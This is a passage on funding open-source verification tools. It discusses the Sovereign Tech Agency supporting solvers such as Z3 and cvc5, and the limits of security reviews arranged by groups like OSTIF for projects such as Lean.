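Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses government money to support open-source software that many other systems rely on, and its contracts can cover maintenance as well as new features. Z3 and cvc5 would be good candidates because so many verifiers depend on them. A contract could pay for work that rarely leads to a paper, such as reviewing outside contributions or documenting simplification rules so that solvers can produce complete proofs. This funding would be harder to justify for most neural network verifiers, which have few users outside research and may be obsolete within a few years.

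Nonprofits such as the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund arrange security reviews of open-source projects, usually with money from companies or foundations. A review brings in people who didn't write the code, but it lasts only a few weeks or months, and the maintainers must still fix the problems it finds. Security reviewers tend to look for ways to attack a program, so they might find the memory bug in Lean's runtime but miss an invalid lemma about strings, unless the sponsor also pays for someone who understands the mathematics.
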